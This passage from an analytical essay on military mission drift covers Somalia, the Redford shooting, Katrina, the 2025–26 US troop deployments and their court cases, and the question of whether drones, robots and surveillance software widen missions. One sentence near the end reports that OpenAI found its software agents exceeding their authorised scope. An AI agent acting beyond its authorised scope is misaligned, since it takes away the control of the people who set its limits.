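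The search for Aidid meant fighting in a crowded city. On 12 July American helicopters fired missiles into a house where leaders of Aidid's clan were meeting. The Red Cross counted 54 dead, but the UN gave a much lower figure. Survivors and others said many of those present were elders who had come to discuss peace. On 3 and 4 October, during a raid to seize two of Aidid's aides, Somali fighters shot down two helicopters, and 18 American soldiers died in the battle. Estimates of Somali deaths range from about 300 to more than 1,000, many of them civilians.

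The votes in New York look like mission leaps, since governments knew what they were approving, if not what it would involve. Siegel suspected, but was not sure, that a mission transition was also under way in Washington. He read the record as showing that the Clinton administration was moving towards a new policy in 1993 while troops kept pursuing the goals set after the attacks on UN and American forces. If he was right, some of the soldiers and Somalis killed in October died over a goal that the White House was already giving up. It is hard to prove a change of policy that nobody put into an order.

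*Mission Creep* reports that Pentagon officials used that phrase about Somalia when they testified to Congress. The phrase fits poorly because the deployment grew openly. It ended for reasons that had little to do with its mandate. Clinton set a withdrawal date after television showed a crowd dragging a dead American soldier through the streets, and the Security Council suspended the arrests in November. When the last UN troops left in March 1995, Aidid was free and Somalia had no national government.

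### A goatherd in Redford, Texas

On the evening of 20 May 1997, Esequiel Hernández, an 18-year-old American high-school student, was grazing his family's goats near Redford, a village of about a hundred people beside the Rio Grande. He carried an old .22 rifle. Four marines in camouflage were hiding in the brush to watch a suspected smuggling route for the Border Patrol, and the villagers did not know they were there.

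The marines said that Hernández fired twice in their direction. His family thought that, if he fired at all, he was probably scaring off an animal and didn't know anyone was in the bushes. The team followed him for about twenty minutes. Its leader, Corporal Clemente Banuelos, then shot him from more than 200 yards away, and later said that Hernández had been raising his rifle at another marine. Texas investigators questioned this account, partly because of the angle at which the bullet entered Hernández's body. Hernández bled to death before medical help reached him. Grand juries declined to indict Banuelos, and the government later paid the family a settlement.

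The marines were doing roughly what their superiors had sent them to do. Decisions higher up had already expanded the mission. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the army from police work unless Congress allows it. In 1981 Congress made it easier for the armed forces to help the police with equipment, training and information. In 1989 the Pentagon set up a task force in El Paso to support drug investigations along the border, and by the 1990s this support included armed patrols that hid near people's homes. Each step was an open decision, and it is hard to say which one went too far.

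The Marine Corps review of the killing, by Major General John Coyne, and a separate inquiry by a House subcommittee under Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican, were both critical.

- Training. Marines learn to be aggressive, and the team had little preparation that would have prepared it for meeting residents who had every right to be there.
- Rules. The marines had permission to defend themselves, and a colonel at the task force said within days that they had followed their rules of engagement. But the team was hidden and could have stayed hidden or pulled back. By following Hernández, it made a confrontation more likely. The Pentagon later wrote separate rules on force for troops who helped drug investigators.
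- Command. The marines worked for the Border Patrol but took orders from a military operations centre, where a junior marine told Banuelos by radio that he could fire back. Border Patrol agents had met Hernández some months before, after he fired his rifle near them in the dark, and knew that he took it out with his goats. This apparently never reached the marines.

The last failure was probably the easiest to prevent. If a briefing had mentioned that a local boy with a rifle grazed goats there in the evening, the four frightened men might have understood the two shots differently.

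Redford is a mixed example of mission drift. The marines may have changed their task when they stopped watching a trail and began following a person. Otherwise they stayed within their mandate, which was a bad idea so close to a village, even if followed perfectly. The Pentagon suspended armed ground patrols of this kind two months later. From 1999 it required the defence secretary or his deputy to approve any new ones, which moved the decision from a regional task force to an official whom Congress could question in public. The task force continued with other work.

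### Why didn't the troops in New Orleans take over policing?

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, the conditions for mission drift seemed to be present. The police force had partly collapsed, and journalists and officials reported looting, snipers and gangs. About 20,000 federal troops arrived, many from combat units, alongside some 50,000 members of the National Guard, the part-time soldiers whom state governors normally command.

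The federal troops searched flooded houses, evacuated people, handed out food and water, and cleared debris. They also carried weapons on street patrols, which must have felt like policing to anyone who met them, but they largely left arrests to others. Most left within about two months.

The law was one of at least four differences from the other deployments. The Posse Comitatus Act kept federal troops out of police work unless President George W. Bush invoked the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use them to enforce the law at home. His officials considered invoking it. Governor Kathleen Blanco of Louisiana refused to hand over control of her National Guard, and Bush decided not to override her. Another president did override a governor in 2025, over the deployment in Los Angeles.

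Another difference was that others could do the policing. The National Guard, under Governor Blanco, had the legal power to help the police, and officers came in from other states. Freeland's soldiers in Belfast had no similar forces to leave the policing to.

The commander mattered too. Lieutenant General Russel Honoré, a Louisianan who led the federal force, walked through the city shouting at soldiers and police to point their guns at the ground. Almost all the residents needed rescuing, and he treated them accordingly.

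Finally, and perhaps most importantly, the troops in New Orleans had no enemy. Most of the stories about snipers and gangs turned out to be false or exaggerated, and the flood receded without any fighting. The mission in Somalia also began as relief, with a commander-in-chief who stressed its limits, but armed men with a stake in the food supply drew it into a war. If someone had killed 24 soldiers in New Orleans, as happened in Somalia, the legal barrier might not have held for long.

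One case can't show which of these differences led to its success. The legal limit is at least the easiest to copy, and other events in the city suggest that the danger lay in policing. On 4 September 2005 New Orleans police officers fired on unarmed people at the Danziger Bridge, killing two and wounding four. They were local officers rather than soldiers, but they had heard a report of shots at police, rushed to the scene and fired at the people they found there, which is close to what happened in the Bogside.

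The larger response did drift in one respect. In June 2006, after a run of murders, the city's mayor asked for the Guard again, and about 300 members returned to patrol the streets until early 2009. Congress also widened the Insurrection Act in 2006 to cover natural disasters, so that a future president could more easily invoke it after one, which Bush had not done. Every state governor objected, and Congress repealed the change in 2008.

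### When is a change of mission reasonable?

Officers and politicians often use "mission creep" to dismiss proposals they dislike. Richard Holbrooke, the American diplomat who negotiated the peace in Bosnia, complained that the military never defined the term and used it only to kill other people's ideas. The habit did harm in early 1996, when Serb-held suburbs of Sarajevo passed to the Bosnian government and gangs set fire to flats and threatened Serbs who wanted to stay. NATO troops nearby mostly watched because stopping arson was police work, which their commanders considered outside the mission, although expanding it slightly would have saved some people's homes.

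Growth beyond a mandate isn't wrong in itself. The marines who repaired utilities in northern Iraq were plainly right to do it. But people can defend almost any expansion as a response to new facts, and in these cases the facts were true. There were guns in the Lower Falls, the IRA was bombing and shooting people in 1971, and gunmen had killed 24 peacekeepers in Mogadishu. If a new fact were enough to justify an expansion, all of these would be justified.

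The deployments also created some of the new facts. The curfew turned Catholics in Belfast against the army, which made the district more dangerous for soldiers and so seemed to justify harsher methods. Internment led to the march in Londonderry. The killings there brought recruits to the Provisional IRA, whose attacks gave the army more to do. In Mogadishu, the July missile strike united much of Aidid's clan behind him. Siegel's four types describe who changes a mission, but they don't account for a force responding to trouble that it partly caused.

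His practical advice is more useful for detecting it. He says planners should write down their assumptions, each with a way to check whether it still holds. When one fails, they should review the mission, the size of the force and its tasks together. In 1969 the assumption was that troops would leave within days, and it was false within a fortnight. Under this advice, the government would then have had to decide what it wanted soldiers to do for a year, and who would tell them to stop. The hunt for Aidid relied on the assumption that peacekeepers could arrest a warlord in his own city without fighting the people around him. By mid-July that was clearly untrue, but the hunt went on for almost three more months.

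Siegel's ranking of the dangers is less convincing. Officials with the proper authority openly ordered both internment and the hunt for Aidid, and both did at least as much harm as the quieter kinds of drift. Openness does help voters know whom to blame, and in Somalia it left a clear paper trail that critics could use to argue for ending the mission. But proper authorization made little difference to families in Ballymurphy or Mogadishu.

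Nobody can judge these choices with full confidence. The Ministry of Defence warns its officers that nobody can know what would have followed if a commander had decided differently. Northern Ireland was close to civil war in 1969, and it might have had a terrible decade even without the curfew and internment. Equally, people who defend those measures can't show that things would have been worse without them.

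## How did the American troop deployments of 2025 and 2026 expand?

In June 2025 President Donald Trump sent about 4,700 troops to Los Angeles to protect federal staff and buildings during protests against immigration raids. Five weeks later some of them were blocking a road near a cannabis farm 80 miles away. The expansion is unusually easy to trace because California sued, and officers testified about their instructions at a three-day trial before Judge Charles Breyer that August. His findings are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025). The deployments in Los Angeles, in Washington and on the Mexican border all used human troops, so any lesson for automated guards is an inference.

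### Who commands the troops, and may they police?

The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to wilfully use the armed forces to "execute the laws", except where the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. (A posse comitatus was the group of citizens a sheriff could call on for help.) In 1876 federal troops stood near polling places in three Southern states so that former slaves could vote, and the Act was largely Southern Democrats' way of keeping those troops out. But its sponsor also warned that a president could provoke resistance and then use the army to impose his will.

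Judges have mostly asked how closely soldiers were involved in police work. For example, the navy may hold a prisoner on a ship for the FBI, and the air force may pass on information about an unidentified aircraft. But soldiers may not take a direct, active part in enforcing the law or exercise compulsory power over civilians.

The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which a president can use when a state asks for help, when resistance makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when a state can't or won't protect people's constitutional rights. In Los Angeles, Trump instead relied on section 12406, a lesser-known law for calling the National Guard into federal service. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, lists its three conditions: an invasion or the danger of one, a rebellion or the danger of one,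 or a president who is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws".

The same Guard soldier can work for different commanders at different times, and his powers depend on which one he is working for.

| Status of the Guard | Who commands | May it police? |
|---|---|---|
| State duty | Governor | Yes, within state law |
| State duty with federal money | Governor | Usually yes |
| Federal service | President | No, unless an exception applies |
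| Washington's own Guard | President | The government says yes; opponents dispute it |

Trump's call-up therefore gave him command of California's Guard but took away its power to police. On 7 June, the day of the call-up, an official at the army headquarters that ran the operation said so at a briefing, and Breyer found that everyone present had agreed.

### From guarding buildings to blocking roads

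The unrest in Los Angeles was violent but limited. Protesters threw lumps of concrete at federal officers, tried to ram a garage gate with large rubbish bins and, in a nearby city, threw a firebomb. Over the first two days they damaged two federal buildings and three government vehicles. The only recorded injury to an officer was to a wrist. Breyer found that the city's police and the county's deputies had kept control.

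Trump's order covered federal staff, federal property and federal "functions", wherever protests were happening or were "likely to occur". It did not mention Los Angeles or California. Because a mandate that broad is hard to exceed, the deployment is an awkward example of mission drift. According to Breyer, the troops did break the law, largely because of what their superiors told them.

The training slides listed twelve forbidden police functions, but instructors told the troops orally that four of them (security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control) were allowed if the purpose was protection. Nobody put this exception in writing at first, and a witness testified that it came "all the way from the top" of the Defense Department.

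On 10 June an army representative emailed federal agencies about how to word their requests for troops. They were to write "protection" instead of "security", and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance". If they could not describe a task in "protection" terms, the army could not do it. Breyer saw this as an attempt to get around the Act. That seems more likely than an attempt to screen out unlawful requests, because the department never explained to the agencies what "protection" meant, and a request could pass with only a change of wording.

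On 23 June Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the exception in a memo. It allowed troops to accompany federal staff at their work, set up perimeters, control crowds, and briefly detain and search people. Five days before the memo, more than 300 troops had supported a drug raid 140 miles from the city.

| Date in 2025 | Place | Troops | What they did | Danger at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June | Long Beach | Number not given | Blocked a boulevard while agents looked for a man who had thrown rocks | Not given |
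| 18 June | Mecca, 140 miles from downtown | Over 300 | Formed a perimeter with riot shields outside a marijuana farm | No specific threat |
| 7 July | MacArthur Park, Los Angeles | About 80 | Waited in military vehicles and blocked traffic | Planners expected crowds; nobody resisted |
| 10 July | Carpinteria, 80 miles | 100 to 120 | Helped to block a road near a cannabis farm | No specific threat |
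| 10 July | Camarillo, 50 miles | About 80 | Kept people and vehicles away from a raid | A crowd was throwing rocks |

The deployment in Camarillo was the closest to the original task. Agents there had cancelled their request for troops and called them in only after a crowd began to damage the agents' vehicles. In Carpinteria, troops mainly saved the agents time by staffing roadblocks for them. A video shows soldiers turning back a woman with a megaphone.

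The planning slides for the operation in MacArthur Park describe it as a "show of presence", and it was not meant to catch anyone in particular. The only risk the slides list in staying away is that federal agents might look less responsive and deter fewer people elsewhere. Hegseth approved the operation himself. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the troops, had objected to an earlier plan for Father's Day, when the park would be crowded. According to Breyer, a Homeland Security chief named Bovino responded by questioning Sherman's loyalty to the country. The operation eventually took place on a Monday, with the troops outside the park, so Sherman's objection probably helped.

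Sherman also gave the best explanation of why the deployment grew. Federal agencies, he testified, "always wanted military there, and we had plenty of capacity to do that." Until mid-July, troops went along on about three-quarters of the operations that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) carried out in and around Los Angeles. Once thousands of soldiers are waiting in a city, it is hard to refuse an agency that asks for eighty. Senior officials had also created the exception that let these requests through, whereas in Londonderry in 1972 a colonel went beyond his superior's order.

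Nothing in the findings suggests that the troops shot anyone. A Marine put a veteran in plastic handcuffs for about 25 minutes after he twice tried to enter a federal building and did not stop when asked. Breyer thought this too isolated to violate the Act. A more widespread problem was that people could not tell soldiers from ICE agents. Some agents wore camouflage much like the soldiers', and body armour hid some soldiers' names. At the trial, neither Sherman nor the head of ICE's local deportation office could say whether several people in photographs were soldiers or agents. A resident who wanted to complain about one of them would have been even less likely to know.

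### Does protection justify policing?

The government argued that none of this broke the Act. Its lawyers said that the president's constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" carries an inherent power to protect federal property, staff and functions. They relied on two Supreme Court cases. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the court ruled for a deputy marshal who had killed a man who attacked one of its justices, and remarked that a president could use soldiers to guard the mail. In *In re Debs* (1895), after a huge railway strike, it wrote that the army could compel obedience to the nation's laws in an emergency.

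This argument has some merit, because a federal government that could not protect its own staff would depend on the goodwill of governors who might oppose its policies. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that Black pupils could attend a white school against the governor's wishes. Few people now think he was wrong, but he invoked the Insurrection Act to do it.

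Breyer replied that the Posse Comitatus Act allows only express exceptions, and an inherent power is not express. When the Supreme Court refused to let President Harry Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War in 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Breyer also thought the older cases proved little, because Neagle was a marshal rather than a soldier, the guarded mail was a hypothetical example, and *Debs* concerned the powers of the federal government as a whole, not whether a president could send troops on his own authority.

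Breyer's most practical objection was that the exception would have no limit. Tax agents and workplace-safety inspectors also face some danger, so soldiers could accompany them too. At trial, the government made this worry more credible by claiming it could send troops as "a preventative measure" even where the military saw little or no risk. He added that, even if a protective power existed, the troops at MacArthur Park, Mecca and Carpinteria had not been using it to protect anyone.

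Mirasola (2025), in *The Lingering Uncertainty in Judge Breyer's Newsom v. Trump Ruling*, found a gap in this reasoning. Breyer rejected the government's theories of a protective power but let troops keep guarding federal buildings, without identifying the law that allowed it. Mirasola, a law professor and former Pentagon lawyer, also asks how soldiers could guard a building without patrols, searches or seizures, all of which the judge banned. Breyer's partial answer, in a footnote, is that soldiers who protect property are usually not enforcing the law. That seems right for a soldier standing at a door, but less clearly so once he handcuffs a visitor. Guarding a building is at least visibly limited to one place, while protecting federal "functions" can take troops wherever federal agents go.

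### Was the call-up lawful?

Whether Trump could take command of the Guard is a separate question from what the troops could then do. Breyer blocked the call-up within days. On 19 June, in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, let the call-up stand while the case continued. They held that courts should ask only whether the president had a plausible basis and acted in good faith. Another panel then relied on that decision when it lifted a block on troops in Portland, Oregon. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* reports that the Portland decision rested partly on data the Justice Department later admitted was false.

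On 10 December Breyer ordered the government to return the troops to Governor Gavin Newsom, but the Ninth Circuit put that order on hold two days later. On 23 December, in a case about Illinois, the Supreme Court read "regular forces" as probably meaning the armed forces rather than civilian officers. To call up the Guard on this ground, a president would therefore have to show that those forces could not execute the laws, which makes sense only where they may lawfully do so.

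This made two of the government's arguments conflict. It had said that protecting federal staff was not law enforcement, to avoid the Posse Comitatus Act. But if so, the need for protection could hardly show that the president was unable to execute the laws. Murguia notes in *State of Oregon v. Trump* that the decision was provisional, since the court was only refusing to suspend a lower court's order. But it was enough to end the deployments, and the troops received orders to leave Los Angeles that month.

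On 23 October 2026 the same three appeal judges ruled for California by two to one. RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) reports that the majority found that neither of the conditions Trump had relied on was met. The majority held that scattered violence during protests was not a rebellion, which Judge Jennifer Sung said had to be armed, organised and directed against the government as a whole. It also held that Trump had taken a power that the Constitution gives to Congress.

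Judge Mark Bennett dissented because he thought the court should not have ruled when the government wanted to drop its appeal, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*. This is a fair procedural objection, since courts normally let parties drop their appeals. The majority worried that a party could drop an appeal to avoid a binding defeat and then make the same arguments again. The majority's view seems better here, because the troops had already left and the president might send more.

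Somin says the ruling found the call-up "likely illegal", which is more cautious than some headlines, and that it has little immediate effect. It will bind later panels of the same court, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump's California National Guard deployment unlawful*, which relays a report by The Hill. That should help the next governor who objects. But the ruling came more than sixteen months after the first soldiers arrived, too late to help anyone they had turned back at a roadblock.

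### What may the troops do once they arrive?

Judge Breyer's injunction of 2 September 2025 told the Defense Department not to use troops in California for arrests, searches, security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and several other police tasks without a valid exception. He did not order the 300 remaining Guard troops to leave. He saw the injunction as essentially telling the department to follow its own training slides, without the oral additions. He delayed it for ten days, and the Ninth Circuit put it on hold before it took effect. No appeals court seems to have decided yet whether the troops broke the Posse Comitatus Act.

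The appeal judges have hinted at support for each side. Courthouse News reports that Bennett, at a hearing, had trouble seeing why a law for calling up the Guard "to execute the laws" would not itself be an exception to the Act. California's lawyer answered that the law authorises the call-up but not particular kinds of police work. Mirasola had made a similar argument from the wording, that the Insurrection Act lets a president call up troops and use them, whereas section 12406 only lets him call them up.

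Sung's majority, on the other hand, wrote that the government had found no authority allowing the military to enforce the law in California. This supports Breyer's reading, but the majority was deciding who commanded the Guard, so a later court could still treat roadblocks differently. A general writing rules for the next deployment would not know for certain whether soldiers could direct traffic.

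Even a clear ruling might be hard to enforce. The Act is a criminal law, so charges would have to come from federal prosecutors, who work for the same executive branch that sends the troops. Breyer thought this conflict of interest was a good reason to let states sue.

### Washington's emergency

On 11 August 2025, the day the trial before Judge Breyer began, Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, D.C., and sent in the Guard. Hegseth said the troops would "stand with their law enforcement partners", the "same thing" the Guard had done in Los Angeles. The comparison undercut the government lawyers' argument at the trial that the troops in Los Angeles had only been protecting federal staff, property and functions.

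Washington's National Guard always answers to the president because the city is not a state and has no governor. The government has long held that the Posse Comitatus Act does not bind this Guard in its ordinary role. Several Republican governors also sent troops, which brought the total above 2,000. A trial judge found in November 2025 that the deployment was probably unlawful, but an appeals court let it continue. UA.News reports that it was still under way in October 2026.

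Trump's emergency control of Washington's police ended after 30 days, but the Guard stayed. Officials extended its deployment from November 2025 to February 2026, then to the end of 2026. The end date is now reportedly January 2029, the month Trump's term ends and more than three years after the deployment began.

The troops' effect on crime is doubtful. Police recorded 274 homicides in 2023, 187 in 2024 and 127 in 2025. Homicides fell by about 32 per cent both in the year before the troops came and in the year they came, which suggests that most of the decline would have happened anyway. Supporters of the deployment can cite carjackings, which Mayor Muriel Bowser said were 87 per cent lower in the first few weeks than in the same weeks of 2024. But she credited the extra federal officers who arrived at the same time, and thought that Guard troops from other states were an inefficient use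 of resources. The figures can't separate the effect of the soldiers from that of the officers.

Critics also accuse the city's police of recording serious crimes as minor ones. That makes it reasonable to doubt the assault figures, though homicides are much harder to hide.

On 26 November 2025, a gunman shot two members of the West Virginia National Guard near the White House, and one of them, Sarah Beckstrom, died. Trump responded by ordering 500 more troops to Washington. An attack on troops had also led to a larger deployment in Belfast.

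### Turning the border into a base

From April 2025 the administration transferred strips of land along the Mexican border to the armed forces as "national defense areas", which legally belong to existing bases. The one in New Mexico is part of Fort Huachuca, which is in Arizona. Soldiers may detain trespassers on a base, so they can hold anyone who enters one of these strips until a Border Patrol agent arrives. Cushing and Masnick, in *posse comitatus*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, call this a workaround for the Posse Comitatus Act. They are harsh critics of the administration, but the description seems fair, because almost nobody who crosses the strips is trying to enter a military base.

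These powers depend on a boundary that migrants, hikers and ranchers may not notice. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New Mexico dismissed trespassing charges against nearly 100 migrants because there was no evidence that they knew they were entering a military zone.

In 2026 the Justice Department issued a memo that, according to Cushing and Masnick, finds nothing illegal about the military arresting migrants. A soldier who holds a trespasser for the Border Patrol can still claim to be guarding a base, but one who arrests people for breaking immigration law is doing a police officer's job. The memo does not bind the courts, but soldiers generally follow the government's lawyers, as the troops in Los Angeles did when their instructors told them to disregard part of a slide.

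## Does automation make mission drift more likely?

The deployments that expanded in Belfast, Mogadishu and Los Angeles relied on human troops, so they can't show whether missions using autonomous machines would have exceeded their mandates faster. There are several reasons to expect that they would, some much better supported than others. Most of the recorded cases involve sensors or remotely operated machines, so any conclusion drawn from them about autonomous guns is an inference.

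### No soldiers to bring home

A government may feel less pressure to end a deployment once machines do most of the guarding. A camera mast needs electricity and occasional repairs, but an army has to relieve soldiers guarding a road every few months, and each time somebody can ask whether the post is still necessary. Parents also write to politicians when soldiers are shot.

In 2025 this difference became a legal argument. On 2 September the United States began air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that it accused of smuggling drugs. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, gives a president 60 days to end hostilities or get approval from Congress, and that period ran out on 3 November, after the strikes had killed more than 60 people. According to Roll Call's *WH* (2025), a senior official said that the law covered only operations that put American troops "in harm's way".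 The strikes came largely from drones launched from ships too far away for anyone on the boats to hit back. If the official is right, the time limit does not apply to any operation that puts no American troops in danger.

Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* argues that the law applies even when no American is in danger. Congress passed it soon after President Richard Nixon had bombed Cambodia, and chose the word "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict". Presidents of both parties had also reported missile strikes under the law when no American was in danger. This seems the better reading, but Congress would have to enforce it.

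Drones may have been more of a convenience than a cause, since a government that wants to continue fighting can apparently find a reason without them. In 2011 President Barack Obama's lawyers made a similar argument about Libya, where the United States used other aircraft as well as drones. In the 2026 war with Iran, the White House avoided the same deadline by claiming that a ceasefire had ended the hostilities, a claim that Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* also rejects.

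Experiments on public opinion give mixed results. Shelby, in *Prone to Drone*, found that people saw drones as less risky than ground troops and so were more willing to support force. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that such effects were overstated, because leaders may choose drones for conflicts that are especially dangerous for troops. They repeated the design of an earlier study, Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), but led participants to believe that drones or soldiers had been chosen because of the weather. Across three experiments, support for the attack was the same whether it used drones or soldiers. All these studies concern support for using force, not patience with a long deployment, such as a guard post that has stood for three years.

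Drones may also make operations more common without making each one more likely to escalate. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drone operations are less likely to turn into wider conflicts than similar operations with crewed aircraft. But he told MIT News that drones increase "the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force". A town might therefore see more guard posts but fewer battles around them.

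Casualties do not reliably end a deployment. They hastened the American withdrawal from Somalia but led to more troops being sent to Washington. The British army stayed in Northern Ireland for decades while hundreds of its soldiers died. Using machines could plausibly make deployments last longer, but the evidence is weak.

### A bomb robot becomes a bomb

Equipment can also be given a second task because it is already available. On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson killed five police officers in Dallas and wounded seven. Police cornered him in a building, and negotiations failed after hours of intermittent gunfire. The police chief, David Brown, asked his officers for a plan that would put no more of them in danger. They used a remotely operated bomb-disposal robot to place a pound of explosive behind a wall beside Johnson, and the blast killed him. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use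 of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016) describes this as reportedly the first time American police had used a ground robot to kill a suspect.

Brown said that his officers had improvised the idea in 15 or 20 minutes. The department's records support him. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* found only a seven-slide presentation from 2003, which did not mention using the robot as a weapon. The robot had reached the department two months earlier, through a programme that passes surplus military equipment to the police. Nobody had written a rule about killing with it, apparently because the idea had not occurred to anyone.

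Although the robot's task changed, the police were still trying to stop a gunman, so the change was smaller than it sounds. Police are already allowed to kill someone who is shooting at them if nothing milder will work, and one expert quoted by James saw no basic ethical difference between the robot and a sniper's rifle. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that a grand jury declined to charge the officers.

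Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told the radio station KFYO that when things become easy and cheap enough to do, "they get overdone". In late 2022, however, an Associated Press report found that American police had rarely used robots to confront or kill suspects.

### San Francisco changes its mind in a week

By then, San Francisco was deciding whether to permit the tactic in advance. A new California law required police departments to list their military-style equipment and get approval for its uses. The city's police had acquired their robots between 2010 and 2017, mainly for bomb work, but had not previously addressed using force with them, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). The department had no plans to fit the robots with guns, but it wanted permission to use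 them to deliver explosive charges in extreme cases, if the chief or one of two senior deputies authorised it.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to three on 29 November 2022 to let police use lethal robots. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022) reports that, after protests, the board voted a week later to ban them for the time being and sent the issue back to a committee. Police could still send robots to look at dangerous scenes. Some officials complained that nothing had changed in that week to justify the reversal. The robots had not changed, but many residents had heard about the plan only after the first vote.

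San Francisco is good evidence that a new use for old equipment can be stopped, but it took a law that required the police to ask for approval in public before an emergency. The police in Dallas made their decision during an emergency, in less than an hour.

### A border drone over Minneapolis

On 29 May 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, a Predator drone from the border agency CBP circled Minneapolis. *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Flew a Predator Surveillance Drone Over Minneapolis* (McKay and Mehrotra, 2020) uses flight logs to trace it from a base in North Dakota to a holding pattern about 6,100 metres above the city, where it stayed for roughly an hour and a half. According to WRAL's *Customs and Border Protection drone flew over Minneapolis to provide live video*, CBP said the drone was there to provide live video to federal law enforcement, but would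 not name the agency that had asked for it.

Minneapolis lies within the border zone, about 185 kilometres deep, where CBP has jurisdiction, so the flight was not obviously outside the agency's legal area. But it was well outside what most people understand by guarding a border. According to POGO, a group that monitors the US government, CBP confirmed that it had earlier used a Predator to watch protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016 and 2017.

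The drone's video could also be used for other purposes. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP Has Not Ensured Safeguards for Data Collected Using Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) found weaknesses that exposed the surveillance systems to misuse by insiders and outsiders. CBP's managers accepted the report's recommendations.

EPIC (2020), a privacy group, quotes a CBP statement that the drone left once the agency that had requested it decided it was no longer needed. A crewed helicopter could also have filmed the protest. These cases are fairly strong evidence that agencies reuse equipment, but weaker evidence that automation is the reason, since British soldiers in Belfast acquired new tasks just as readily. The main difference may be that machines are easier to lend, because an agency can share a video feed or a database without sending anyone.

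### One official can suspend the prohibitions

CBP belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which revised its rules on AI in September 2026. The directive forbids staff from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or seizures, and it bans improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. But a new clause lets the department's chief AI officer waive "any requirement", including the prohibitions.

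To grant a waiver, the officer must coordinate with relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons, according to MeriTalk. The officer cannot permit anything that breaks the law, regulations or government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop for *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He objected that the clause requires no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

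That is a little too strong, since most organisations need some way to make exceptions. A documented waiver is also better than what happened in Los Angeles, where instructors made exceptions orally and agencies reworded their requests. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also has a waiver, but its use must be reported to Congress. DHS could easily have included a similar duty to report and an automatic end date. The articles describe the officer's power to make exceptions but no exception the officer has made, so they are evidence only of an opportunity for drift.

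The public might not find out about a waiver. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and its immigration agency, ICE, have fallen short of even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, writes that the department avoids classifying tools as high-risk by pointing out that a human reviews their output. The new directive requires human oversight only for "high-impact" uses, in which the software's output is a principal basis for a significant decision. If Froude is right, the department can therefore avoid a formal duty of oversight by citing the human review it says already takes place.

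The directive also requires parts of the department to share AI models, code and data where the law allows, with exceptions for risks to privacy and public safety. Sharing saves money, but Bowman worries that officials will review a model for one mission and another office will use it for a second, where the effects on people's rights may be quite different. For example, an office might take software that performs well at finding people stranded in a desert and use it to help follow people home from a protest. The change would not show up in the budget, because nobody would have to buy anything or hire anyone.

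### When a setting changes the mission

Such a change could be small at the hypothetical checkpoint. Suppose its sensors cover a half-circle with a radius of 100 metres, and a technician increases the radius to 150. The area covered grows by 125 per cent, from about 15,700 to 35,300 square metres, and now includes the market. Lowering the alarm threshold from 70 points to 65 would also flag the man who jogs home with a phone and headphones but no coat. No officer has announced a new mission, and the man has no way to learn that he now counts as a threat.

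Something like this happened in Mountain View, California, where police use roadside cameras from Flock Safety to read number plates. From August to November 2024, a "nationwide" search setting let federal agencies search data from the one camera then in operation. Mountain View Police Department said Flock had turned the setting on without its permission or knowledge. Flock also did not tell the police when it turned the setting off, according to the local newspaper Mountain View Voice (2026). The newspaper found that a second setting gave agencies across California access to all the city's cameras for 17 months, although city policy required each agency to get permission first.

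The police say they found the federal searches through an audit they had started themselves, but the newspaper says the police found them after it requested public records. By either account, more than a year passed before the city knew. ABC7's *Mountain View suspends license plate readers* quotes Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at EFF, as saying that "sometimes, the wrong box gets checked".

The unauthorized sharing of a California city's Flock camera data is the best evidence that automation can cause drift in a way that human guards would not. A police officer would probably notice if agencies from across the country started asking him which cars he had seen. But the technology also made the deployment easy to reverse. The Record's *California city turns off Flock cameras after company shared data without authorization* reports that the police chief turned off all 30 cameras in February 2026,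 whereas the British government needed years to withdraw its troops from Northern Ireland.

Software agents given a goal can also exceed their authorised scope without anyone changing a setting, as OpenAI reported of its own agents in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

### Can software keep a mission within its limits?

The same features could make a mandate stricter. On Bloody Sunday, Brigadier MacLellan's order not to chase people down Rossville Street never reached the company that drove into the Bogside. Software can apply the same limit to every machine at once and check it before every shot. The following paragraphs describe how such limits could work at the checkpoint, but do not report how well they have worked.

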